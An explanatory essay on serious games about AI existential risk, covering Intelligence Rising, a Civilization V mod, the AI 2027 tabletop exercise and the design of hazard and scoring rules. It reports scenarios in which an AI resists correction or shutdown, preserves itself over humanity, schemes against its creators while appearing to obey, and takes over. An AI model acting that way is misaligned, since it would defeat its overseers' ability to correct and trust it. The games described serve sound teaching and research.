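# Games that teach existential risk: how they represent AI as both a benefit and a danger, and what players learn

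## What these games are and what they try to teach

Games about existential risk put players in charge of a technology that could greatly improve human life and could also end it. In most recent games, that technology is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the players act as presidents, defence ministers, company executives and heads of laboratories. Some are tabletop games, some run in a web browser, and some fill a hall for a day. Almost all are serious games, designed mainly to teach, train or explore a question. The University of Groningen's *Serious games* page describes such games as having "a clear objective beyond fun".

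### The danger the games represent

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This wording follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*, which restates a definition from 2002. The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, so a game can end in existential catastrophe with all its characters alive.

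The usual argument that AI poses such a risk is about alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend. Suppose engineers build a system more capable than any human and get its goals slightly wrong. Most goals are easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more resources, so the system has a reason to resist correction, and its makers may be unable to correct it. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes the result as "relentless optimisation" that leaves the planet uninhabitable for humans. The survey also includes a catastrophe in which the machines obey, and a ruthless few use robot armies and propaganda tailored to each person to hold power permanently. Among the hopes it describes are that machines that share human interests might end disease and ageing, and find new sources of energy.

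More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of evidence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report states that humans might lose control if AI systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, and that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely.

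Some sceptics doubt that such capable machines are near. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science cited by Fortune (2025), has written that AI based on large language models cannot match humans across all domains, given how people use common sense and learn from a few examples. Marcus was judging the methods of the time, so his objection needs rechecking with each new generation of models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to be a "normal technology", with effects on the scale of the internet's that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

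Competition may add to the danger. In a race dynamic, each rival cuts back on safety for fear that another will finish first. Even cautious researchers may do this if they think a rival laboratory is less cautious. Games convey this pressure especially well because competing players can feel it without knowing how AI works.

### Four formats

Designers work in four main formats. The figures below are typical ones, and individual games stray from them.

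| Format | Players | Length | What players may do | Who decides the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | 2 to 6 | an hour or two | choose among the moves in the rules | the players, by applying the rules |
| Computer game, or modification of one | usually 1 | minutes to many evenings | choose among the options in the program | the program |
| Tabletop exercise | about 4 to 20 | about half a day | attempt anything plausible for their role | a facilitator |
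| Megagame | dozens, in many teams | most of a day | attempt anything plausible, if other teams allow it | several facilitators |

The feature in the last column has the largest effect on what a player can learn. Public Policy Design's *Serious games to save the planet* (2023), a post on a British government blog, contrasts video games, whose rules are often opaque, with board games, whose rules players must learn and keep negotiating. A board-game player who finds the odds of catastrophe implausible can read them on the card and dispute them. *Design of Serious Games for Understanding Resilient and Responsible AI*, by Kaji, Kuribayashi and colleagues, describes a Japanese card game in which the AI team of a company or local government balances performance against governance while incidents occur. In the browser-based *AI Governance Strategy Game*, by contrast, a single player tries to keep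 humanity alive by picking a global posture, institutions, regulations and technical controls from menus, and the program applies the rules. A modification of the commercial strategy game *Civilization V* also leaves the rules to the program, but takes much longer to play.

A tabletop exercise is a session in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. A facilitator runs it and usually decides what the players' actions lead to, which designers call adjudication. Adjudication can rest on fixed rules, dice, human judgement or a language model. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a loosely structured version with four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiated and then took private and public actions. The facilitator worked out the consequences, sometimes with a random number generator,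 and announced them as a "world update". In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, but the public was mostly content thanks to a universal basic income. China was preparing a small city on Mars. Somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work), and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

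Other hosts run the exercise differently. *AGI development role playing game*, a set of instructions written by a player of one such exercise, divides 8 to 20 players into four groups that keep their goals and weaknesses secret from each other. Contrary Research uses an AI game master, which processes five teams' moves at once, without dice. Outcomes depend on what the language model rates as good strategy, though according to the game's page they depend on the quality of the strategy itself. Players cannot inspect how the model makes that judgment, just as they cannot inspect the code of a video game.

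In a megagame, so many conversations happen at once that nobody can follow them all, and players act on rumour and partial news. A role-play at Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences was close to a megagame. Its teams started with unequal research budgets and talent, and they shared the room with an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. Over nine rounds, the game master introduced world events, including a cyberattack that grounded all air traffic, after which teams could not physically move their representatives. *Experimental Automata*, from the investment firm Lux Capital, is as large as a megagame, with up to 60 players, but gives them little of the same freedom because at each summit everyone votes for one of three options.

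People use the labels for these games loosely. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) used the words "board game" for Intelligence Rising, the best-known AI exercise, which is mostly four or five hours of talking in role. The confusion is understandable, since the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER), where the exercise began, lists five versions on its *Intelligence Rising* page, including an online role-play, a free-form one for large groups and an actual board game.

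### From wargames to AI games

All these exercises descend from the Prussian wargame. Avin and colleagues date it to the late 18th century. Brammer, Vora and colleagues, in *Science 2030*, follow the historian Peter Perla in dating its serious beginning to the early 19th century, when Baron von Reisswitz and his son developed an exercise to teach strategy to the Prussian General Staff. The dates probably differ because of different definitions of a wargame, since chess-like war games existed in German lands by the 1780s. The Reisswitz game added maps, dice and an umpire, the forerunner of today's facilitator.

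Cold War researchers designed games in which players led governments instead of regiments. At the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, teams in the 1950s played national leaders in invented crises while umpires ruled on which moves were plausible. Climate games later had players confront a shared problem rather than an enemy. In World Climate, for example, players negotiate emission cuts as national delegations. The *Serious Games Cookbook* collects guidance on games about adapting to climate change. Games about AI draw on both traditions because players face both rivals and a common danger.

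Games about AI futures are recent. In 2017 Shahar Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about AI futures, which, in CSER's words, "did not end well". Avin began developing a similar game, and by early 2020 the project had held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In 2022 a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over Avin's game, Intelligence Rising, and more than 250 people from governments, technology firms and think tanks have since taken part. *Connections*, a storytelling game from a December 2018 workshop, had three to six players build a future together from semi-random prompts, with no winner. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, also became a tabletop exercise, and in 2026 Google DeepMind was showing audiences its own game.

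### Why a game and not a lecture

Designers give roughly three reasons for teaching with games: players experience incentives that a lecturer can only describe, they see a problem from other actors' positions, and they encounter outcomes nobody planned. UPEN's *How a research team turned game designers could innovate Parliaments ability*, an account of a four-hour security simulation for British parliamentarians, makes the first point by comparing reading about chess moves with playing chess. Players needed information to make their decisions, and the account argues that people retain what they have had to seek out. This argument gives a reason to expect learning but does not measure it.

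Avin and colleagues cite experimental work on other actors' viewpoints by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they were only told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When people took the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the real ones far more often. The result is encouraging, but the researchers could look up how those conflicts ended, and nobody can yet do that for a contest over superhuman AI. The experiments also measured how accurate a group's forecast was, not what each member learned.

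Roles also distort judgement. In experiments by Cyert, March and Starbuck, people who saw identical data made different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. Avin and colleagues conclude from this that role-plays need larger and more varied groups. The finding also raises the concern that someone who spends an afternoon playing a technology executive may leave with an executive's view of the evidence.

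Surprise is the reason most specific to AI. DeWeerd, whom Avin and colleagues also cite, found that readers reject predictions that differ from their own, though they would accept the same events in a history book. A game may avoid this resistance by having the players produce the unlikely event themselves. Avin and colleagues ask players to make about one action in ten something they consider only 10% likely.

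None of this makes a game the right tool for every subject. Avin and colleagues list five criteria for problems that suit role-play, taking the first three from Edward Parson and the last two from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong:

1. Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several actors.
2. The actors' options are ambiguous or poorly known.
3. Many complex organisations may have to work together.
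4. Large changes are likely.
5. The decision-makers are in conflict.

The first three conditions rest on the idea that one expert cannot think through so many interacting choices alone. The fourth is there because forecasters can handle small changes by extrapolating from the past, and the fifth because opposition pushes players into moves they would not otherwise think of. Almost everyone would agree that AI meets the first three, but the fourth is contested. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the history of the internet is a fair guide and a role-play has less to add. A designer who picks this format has therefore already taken a side, at least provisionally, on how much change AI will bring.

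Google DeepMind's game, Science 2030, applies the criteria to a gentler subject, science. Brammer and colleagues designed it to explore how AI may affect science and society, because they think science could be AI's most consequential application. They argue that policy papers and roundtables are often too slow or vague for this, and that forecasts and written scenarios do not make people deal with the messiness of human decisions. They write that science fits the first criterion because policymakers, funders, academics and corporate laboratories depend on one another but differ in incentives, timelines and ethics. Avin co-wrote both the criteria and this essay, so the good fit is not independent evidence for the criteria. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announced a public showing of the game on 2 June 2026, with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Technology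 Strategy Roleplay. It describes a simulation of the next five years that should reveal "breakthrough opportunities" as well as risks. Few games in this field give AI's benefits as much attention as its dangers. The company running this one is itself competing to develop AI, and the 2020 role-play included roles for the chief executive of its parent, Alphabet, and the head of Alphabet's AI laboratory.

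### Teaching, exploring and entertaining

Intelligence Rising has tried both to teach and to explore. These aims conflict, because teaching requires each group of players to meet the same lesson, while exploration requires an open ending. CSER gives the game three functions: to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to officials and companies, to pass on lessons from research on AI governance, and to study how these audiences think. For the first two, the designers must already know what players should conclude. The third uses the players as a source of evidence, which is worth less the more the session has steered them. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides for players, contains the same tension. It describes the game as a "sandbox" but also promises dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development".

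Avin and colleagues found that free-form sessions covered topics ranging from espionage to AI and religion, which made patterns hard to identify. The team then fixed the roles and the research options. According to CSER, sessions became more consistent and could be run by facilitators with less expertise. Patterns also became easier to see, though some of them now resulted from the rules.

The need to entertain is a third influence on what games teach. Avin, writing about novels and films, sees no reason to think that a good story is also a good guide to the future, because audiences tire of complexity and like extremes, and writers have to earn a living. Makers of commercial games face the same pressure, and makers of serious games face a milder form of it, since bored players stop playing. Avin and colleagues admit that they sped up technological progress in their game partly for a "more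 engaging and dramatic setting". They tell players this in every debrief, the guided discussion after play that links the game to the real world, but players who leave before then don't hear it.

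## Rules that make AI both useful and dangerous

For players to feel the danger of AI, the same move must bring both the benefit and the danger. Sensible players won't develop AI if doing so only raises the chance of disaster, so they won't learn what might tempt a company or a government to go ahead. If AI only supplies money or research points, players will take all they can get and can ignore the warnings on the cards.

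*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's notes after a test of an AI megagame in Berkeley, proposes one way to make AI both useful and dangerous. Each new model would earn capital for the laboratory that built it, with diminishing returns, but might also turn out to be dangerous. The danger could range from a model finding 400 unknown flaws in a security firm's software to one turning everybody into paperclips, a stock example of a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal. The designer must then choose the hazard rule, which determines how developing AI in the game raises the chance of catastrophe.

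### The *Civilization V* modification

In *Civilization V*, a player leads a people from ancient times to the near future, usually against computer-controlled rivals. The player can win through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. In 2018 CSER released Superintelligence, a modification that replaces the spaceship with AI. Shai Shapira developed it, and Avin managed the project.

The new rules take effect late in the game, when AI technologies become available. At first these simply help the civilisation that has them. The player can then build research centres that produce AI research points, and the first civilisation to collect enough points creates a superintelligence and wins. PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod* quotes the makers' description, in which superintelligence "brings mastery of science to its discoverer". But every research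 centre, including those of rivals, also raises a single worldwide counter of the risk from rogue AI. When the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everybody loses, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's review, *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*.

Safety centres slow the counter. As an invented example, if the world's research centres add 10 points a turn, the counter takes 80 turns to reach 800, and safety centres that halve the rate give everyone another 80 turns. Players can also make AI treaties with other civilisations, according to the summary of a talk by Avin in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*. They may also be tempted to militarise AI, which strengthens their forces but adds a lot to the counter.

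The research earns points for one civilisation but raises the risk for all of them. *topical media & game development*, a guide to patterns in game design, notes that combining individual rewards with shared penalties often creates social dilemmas, in which each player's best choice is bad for the group. Players who can't see why they received a shared penalty may also stop feeling that they have any influence, according to the guide. An on-screen counter addresses that problem by letting players watch the danger grow and know what increases it.

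Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer, however, never felt the dilemma. Playing at the "prince" difficulty, the reviewer was so far ahead of the neighbouring civilisations that militarised AI had no appeal. The reviewer also felt no pressure to build an unsafe number of research centres, because they could wait for safety centres to become available. The reviewer blamed much of this on the difficulty setting and thought a closer contest would have made the choice interesting. If so, the hazard rule creates temptation only when a rival is close enough to make waiting risky.

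The reviewer praised the order in which technologies arrive, which lets players start AI research long before they learn how to make AI safe. This matches a common worry among safety researchers. The reviewer's main complaint was that players can see the limit of 800 on the screen, so they never face the uncertainty that exists in reality, where nobody knows at what point AI would become uncontrollable. The reviewer thought this uncertainty was the best argument for starting safety work early, but conceded that few people would enjoy a game as long as *Civilization* if it could end without warning.

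Players can easily miss the reasons for the danger too. The modification explains them in the game's encyclopedia, but the reviewer found those entries only after finishing the game. An in-game AI adviser could have given the explanations at the right moments. All this is one person's experience of one game, so it is little evidence about players in general. Avin wanted to learn about players' reactions, among other things, according to MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*.

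### Feed the Machine

Feed the Machine, a board game from Concordia University in Montreal, also tempts players to use AI but has no counter. Education News Canada's *Concordia researchers design board game to explore AI ethics* (2026) explains that each player is an intern at a media company who gathers resources to complete articles. Longer articles score more points but take more time. AI tools speed up the writing, but every time players use them or adopt another risky practice, they draw cards with possible consequences, such as misinformation or a hallucination (a falsehood the AI has made up). Ethical choices slow players down but may benefit them later.

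The players sit around a table and can see who is pulling ahead, so they may feel the pressure that Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer missed. Ann-Louise Davidson, who leads the project, says that players eventually stop weighing the ethics of each move and "start optimizing just to keep up". Her remark fits the rules well, but it is a designer's description, and the pilot sessions and the research on them had not yet taken place when the university announced the game in May 2026.

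The stakes are also far smaller than in the *Civilization* modification. A bad card damages an article or spreads a falsehood, but no card ends the world. Feed the Machine is about everyday AI ethics, but it is relevant here because it limits what players know about the risk. A *Civilization* player can weigh the risk as a number, while an intern in Feed the Machine knows that a card is coming but not which one. Players also can't weigh in advance that their work will train an AI system, which they learn only at the end. This apparently includes the work of players who avoided the AI tools.

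A late reveal like this can surprise each player only once, and players who could not have foreseen it may feel tricked instead of responsible. Much then depends on the group's discussion of responsibility and collective decisions afterward. Davidson calls facilitation "crucial" and attributes most of the learning to it.

### Three hazard rules compared

A simplified game makes it easiest to see how much the choice of hazard rule matters. In this game, the players make ten advances, each one a step in AI development.

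With a repeated roll, every advance carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. With a visible counter, the first nine advances are harmless and the tenth is fatal. With a deployment roll, there is no risk until someone uses the AI. The chance of survival is then the number of safety points divided by the number of capability points, capped at 100%. Each advance gives one capability point, and the players in this example have six safety points.

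| Chance of survival after | 5 advances | 9 advances | 10 advances | 20 advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated roll, 5% risk each time | 77% | 63% | 60% | 36% |
| Visible counter, fatal at 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Deployment roll, 6 safety points | 100% | 67% | 60% | 30% |

The 60% for the repeated roll comes from raising 0.95 to the tenth power, which gives 0.599. Players get no warning under this rule, and the eleventh advance is exactly as risky as the first, though a group may feel safe after surviving ten. Waiting doesn't help unless the rules let players use the time to reduce the risk. If safety work halved the risk per advance to 2.5%, the chance of surviving ten advances would rise to 78%.

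The repeated roll can teach the wrong lesson because each group sees only one outcome. If ten groups all make ten advances, about six will survive, and those six may mistake their recklessness for good judgement. A facilitator can counter this in the debrief by rolling the whole sequence again a few times to show that the same choices could have ended the world.

The visible counter involves no luck and shows players exactly how close they are to disaster. A group that understands the rule makes nine advances and stops. Any argument will be about who gets the nine safe advances and whether everyone can be trusted not to take the tenth. This is good practice in dividing up a limited resource. *Civilization* players are in much the same position with their limit of 800, except that they can use safety centres to gain time. But a visible limit leaves players with the idea that they will know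 in advance where disaster begins.

A designer can keep the counter but hide the limit. Suppose the facilitator secretly draws a number from 1 to 20, and catastrophe strikes when the number of advances reaches it. The first advance carries a 5% risk. After nine safe advances, eleven possible numbers remain, so the tenth carries a risk of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Players know the risk is growing but not when catastrophe will strike. This would address Rock Paper Shotgun's objection, and a sudden ending is easier to forgive in a one-hour board game than in *Civilization*.

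At ten advances, the deployment roll gives players the same 60% chance of survival as the repeated roll, but here they can improve their odds before rolling. Two more safety points raise the chance to 80%, and four more make deployment safe. Delay can also hurt them. If they use the time to make two more advances and do no safety work, their chance of survival falls to 50%. They roll only once, when they choose to deploy, and they can all calculate the odds. Intelligence Rising also has a roll at deployment.

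The simplicity has drawbacks. With a deployment roll, no accident can happen in the laboratory, and players can count how much safety they have. In the role-play with three presidents, sources gave widely differing estimates of how safe the new AI was. Acting on such estimates teaches players something about disagreement among experts that they can't learn from counting six tokens.

### When the best score needs a catastrophe

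Players pay attention to whatever earns points, and a scoring rule can undo the work of a hazard rule. Take the repeated roll again. Let each advance earn 10 points, and let a catastrophe reduce the score to zero. A player who plans to make *n* advances and then stop has an expected score, the average over many games, of

10*n* × 0.95^*n*

The first part grows with each advance and the second part shrinks. One more advance raises the expected score as long as 0.95 × 10(*n* + 1) is greater than 10*n*, which is true for every *n* below 19. The two sides are equal at 19, so the expected score peaks at about 71.7 points with either 19 or 20 advances, compared with 59.9 points for stopping at ten.

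A player with 190 points who advances again has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing all 190. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 9.5 points, so advancing is no better or worse than stopping, on average. With fewer points, advancing is the better bet.

The chance of survival is 38% after 19 advances and 36% after 20, so someone who plays this game perfectly destroys the world in nearly two games out of three. Making the technology safer doesn't improve the odds of survival, because the player uses all the extra safety to make more advances. If the risk per advance falls from 5% to 2.5%, the best plan is 39 or 40 advances, and the chance of survival is again 36 or 37%.

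The cause is the score of zero for a catastrophe, which makes human extinction exactly as bad as never having built anything. A designer could instead subtract points for a catastrophe, with larger penalties making the winning strategy more cautious. A penalty of 100 points lowers the best stopping point to 9 or 10 advances, with a 60 to 63% chance of survival. Above 190 points, even the first advance is a bad bet, and sensible players again leave AI alone. Diminishing returns are a gentler way to encourage caution, without any penalty for catastrophe. If each advance earns a tenth less than the one before, the best plan is to stop after 11, with a 57% chance of survival.

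The expected result is much worse with several players. Suppose four players score separately but share the risk, so that a catastrophe wipes out everybody's points. Each player still does best with 19 or 20 advances, whatever the others do, because only that player's own points enter the calculation. If all four make 19, the world has a 2% chance of surviving all 76 rolls, and each player can expect about 4 points. If they had agreed to stop at five advances each, they could have expected about 18 each. Real players won't follow the formula closely, but it shows what the scoring encourages them to do.

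### Making everybody lose

An obvious response is to make catastrophe a loss for every player rather than a low score. The *Civilization* modification has this rule. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* also considers it. Each faction would have its own public conditions for winning, and all the human factions would lose if the AI met its condition first.

Board-game designers know that a player who is going to lose anyway may not mind ending the game for everyone. *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* (2023) illustrates this problem with Twilight Struggle, a two-player board game about the Cold War in which nuclear war makes one player lose and the other win. If both lost instead, a player far behind might prefer mutual destruction to defeat, and since starting a war is easy, nobody could beat an opponent who felt that way. Or both players might avoid the risk of war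 so carefully that the game would contain no brinkmanship. Under the actual rule, a losing player always does better to play on than to start a war, because a small chance of catching up is better than a certain loss.

Twilight Struggle's rule for nuclear war rightly gives players a reason to avoid it, but wrongly implies that one side wins. The player whose turn it is officially loses, so an opponent can sometimes force the loss by boycotting the Olympic Games at the right moment. An AI game that copied the rule would declare one superpower the winner because the other's AI had killed everyone.

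It is harder to say how often losing players wreck a game. According to *Semi Cooperative Games*, an entry in a catalogue of game mechanisms, that depends on whether all the players agree that losing individually while the group survives is better than losing together. Many groups ignore the individual winner and cooperate, while others ignore the common good. The unhappy groups are those with both kinds of player. People who come to an AI exercise from different organisations have had no chance to settle the question over earlier games, so it would help if a facilitator raised it before play starts.

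Presentation may matter as much as the rules. A reader commenting on *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* compared two games in which one player can win or everyone can lose. In Castle Panic the players defend one tower, and every group the reader had played with was content to save it. In a *Doctor Who* game the players race one another and the Daleks along a track, and people kept deciding that if they couldn't win, nobody would. This is only one person's experience, but for an AI game, a central track showing which laboratory is ahead looks riskier than something the players defend together.

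Other fixes change who can win. In Nemesis, a game about survival on a spaceship full of aliens, players have individual objectives and several can succeed at once. League of Gamemakers' *Semi-cooperative Games* describes an unpublished design in which a player could leave the board early and keep the winnings, and suggests this could stop one losing player from making everyone lose. The rule would suit a treasure hunt, but in a game about extinction it gives players an exit that nobody would have in the real world.

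There is also a case for leaving the spite in. Another reader of the same post reported hearing Nemesis players refuse to let the others leave until they had helped with a personal objective, even if that meant everybody died. Governments make roughly similar threats. A third reader concluded that if a hopeless opponent can ruin everything, the leading player should keep the scores close enough that the opponent still has hope. In an AI game, this would be a reason for the leading country to share the benefits of its technology, which is a more interesting lesson than most shared-loss rules produce. The weakness is that a sore loser who ends the world in a game faces no serious consequences, so players learn very little about what a losing government would do.

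A game can instead compare players' scores only if everyone survives. *A class of games I wonder if exists* (2014) sketches games of this type, in which the players either all survive or all lose. This is mathematically the same as scoring zero for catastrophe, so a player who cares only about the expected score will still make 19 or 20 advances. The rule helps only if players accept that surviving with any score is better than risking catastrophe for a higher one, but players who accept that completely will make no advances at all.

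The designer can fix this by making the benefits of AI part of the condition for winning. For example, the group might have to survive and also earn 100 points, enough to end some disease. It then needs exactly ten advances, which gives it a 60% chance of winning under the repeated roll, and an eleventh is not worth the risk. The players now have a reason to build AI and a reason to stop, but they are no longer tempted to go on too long unless some of them also have private goals.

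A designer can also drop the score altogether. Connections, the storytelling game from 2018, has no winner, and *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* considers running a simulation without victory conditions. Players then can't sacrifice the world for points. It calls this version more "scientific" but rejects it on the grounds that players need something to win if the game is to satisfy them. Without a score, temptation has to come from the roles, and a player who doesn't much care about a fictional chief executive's ambitions won't feel it.

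### *Balance of Power*

Chris Crawford faced most of these problems in the 1980s when he designed a game about nuclear war. In his computer game *Balance of Power* (1985), the player leads the United States or the Soviet Union for eight years and tries to gain prestige without starting a war. Crawford (2003) recalled in *Chris Crawford on Game Design* that he wanted to make an "unwar game". He thought games that asked players to be nice to one another were boring, because a game needs conflict. *Balance of Power* therefore has plenty of conflict, and players do well by pressing it, up to a point.

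That point comes in the crises. *Crises*, a chapter of Crawford's book about the game, explains the rules. When one superpower sends troops or aid to a smaller country, the other can object, and the two sides take turns to escalate or back down. The side that backs down loses prestige, and the more the issue mattered, the more it loses. It also looks weak, which encourages its rival to be bolder next time. If the two sides keep escalating, they move through levels of military alert to DefCon 1, which means war and the loss of the game.

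The program decides whether to back down by estimating how strongly each side should feel about the dispute. In Crawford's example, its own outrage is worth 22 points and the player's satisfaction 18, so it stands firm by a margin of 4 points. It also bluffs a little in the early stages, and a random number makes it harder to predict. Players complained that the computer would destroy the world over economic aid to Nigeria. Crawford replied that they had been willing to do the same over something worth even less to them. Each step had looked reasonable because backing down carried a penalty and the next level of alert was not yet war.

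War can also start by accident. The chance depends on the tension between the superpowers, which rises whenever one of them stands firm. Even at DefCon 2, one step from war, an accident is unlikely when tension is low and much more likely when it is high. This rule gives players some warning and a way to reduce the danger, unlike a flat 5% chance at every step, but still leaves room for bad luck. An AI game could similarly tie the risk of each advance to mistrust between laboratories. Crawford chose the size of the risk as a matter of taste, however. *How Balance of Power was Created*, his history of the project, lists lowering the probability of accidental war shortly before release among minor matters of polishing.

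The ending is the best-known part. When a friend asked whether the end of the world would have great graphics, Crawford was disgusted and wrote a message for the final screen. It tells players that they have ignited a nuclear war and that there will be no animated mushroom cloud, and it ends with "We do not reward failure." The message originally appeared in an ordinary window. Then a tester, describing the game to someone else, wrongly said that the screen went black before the message appeared, and within hours Crawford had added the black screen.

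Catastrophes are fun to watch, and the black screen deals with that temptation in a way that scores don't. Someone playing alone also has no reason to act out of spite, because losing can't upset a computer opponent. When two people play, the black screen is the only deterrent. Crawford didn't claim the crises were very realistic. Players can only make threats, so they can't try an inventive solution such as the American blockade of Cuba in 1962.

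Introversion Software's later computer game *DEFCON* does the opposite and awards points for killing enemy civilians with nuclear weapons. The Coding Horror post *DEFCON* describes the game as beginning where *Balance of Power* ended, by "rewarding failure", and admires its grim comedy. The joke works because players already know that nobody wins a nuclear war. People's views of AI are less settled, so a designer who awarded points for an AI catastrophe could not rely on players to see the irony.

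## Who or what plays the AI

The rogue superintelligence in the *Civilization V* modification is only a number on a counter, so it can't make plans, bargain with players or lie to them. A designer who wants an AI that can do these things has to decide who or what will play it. Designers have tried or proposed at least eight options.

| The AI is | Players can learn | Players can't learn |
|---|---|---|
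| a resource | why people want AI | that it might have aims of its own |
| a script or deck of events | how institutions cope with a shock | how an AI would respond to their countermeasures |
| a hidden die roll | how to decide without knowing whether an AI is safe | what it is like to deal with a deceiver |
| a human player | how to bargain with something that has its own goals | what a mind far beyond human ability would do |
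| a team | how copies of an AI might divide up work or fall out | what a mind far beyond human ability would do |
| an online crowd | how it feels to face many more minds than their own | how an AI with one steady purpose would behave |
| a language model | how a present-day AI behaves in the role | how a more advanced one would behave |
| the player | why a harmless-sounding goal could lead to a takeover | how the takeover looks to the people resisting it |

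Games that represent the AI with resources, scripts or dice are easy to run because nobody has to make decisions for it. Scripts work well for exercises about institutions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a session in Washington in which participants worked through crisis scenarios about AI and national security. Contrary Research gives players a timeline that their actions can change. In this timeline, China steals an AI model in a two-hour cyberattack in early 2027. By late 2027, AI systems make a year's progress every week, and the most advanced one turns out to be scheming against its creators while appearing to obey. Because players learn of this deception from a briefing, they never experience trusting the AI and finding out that they were wrong, which would require somebody to play it.

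### The AI 2027 exercise

A person plays the AI in the tabletop exercise of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI that speeds up AI research might lead to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The scenario has a disastrous ending and a more hopeful one. Players can look for other endings in the exercise, but the exercise and the scenario are not independent, because about 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, according to *AI 2027*.

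The group has run the exercise more than 30 times, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Each session takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. Play begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The designers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, which the players can come up with themselves.

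*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement of one session by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists roles for the US government, the leadership and safety team of the leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when a result is uncertain. Each round lasts about 30 minutes and represents one to three months. By default, the AI's abilities grow as fast as the scenario forecasts, and players decide how to respond.

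Most sessions end with superintelligence. Governments sometimes notice too late and lose power to the leading company. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war. The AI follows human intentions in only some sessions.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session of about a dozen people. Other players took the roles of the president and the White House chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would preserve itself if forced to choose between that and doing right by humanity. Each round it became more capable, including at training even stronger AIs.

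The dice reflect the designers' belief, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so good values would be partly luck. Players who think engineers can largely control an AI's values must therefore play under a premise they reject. Still, a roll that can give the AI good values is fairer to these players than always making it a villain.

### A moving timetable

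The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier since it was published. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year at publication, but that their median forecasts were later. A median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

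Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went back to forecasting that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their biggest reason was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

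Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating too quickly. One objection is that METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research and is not evidence that automated research soon leads to superintelligence. Progress might have to wait for data from fields outside AI, for example.

This objection matters more for the exercise than the exact year does. A host can easily change the starting date, and the Montréal session begins in January 2028. But most of the drama comes from the quick step from automated research to superintelligence. If that step took ten years, the player acting as president could wait for better evidence, negotiate a treaty and perhaps lose an election. Because the fast pace is a premise of the exercise, players can't learn from it whether that pace is realistic.

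### A pause and a takeover

One player played two sessions that ended in opposite ways. In one, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects it to be in reality, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans won easily. The set-up resembled Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as the best plan the AI Futures Project could devise rather than a prediction.

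In the other session, China was the worried and competent government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

The player's explanation was bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could keep racing and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so in the first session China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China could not even get partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and unworried. China put all its resources into catching up, but that didn't solve the problem.

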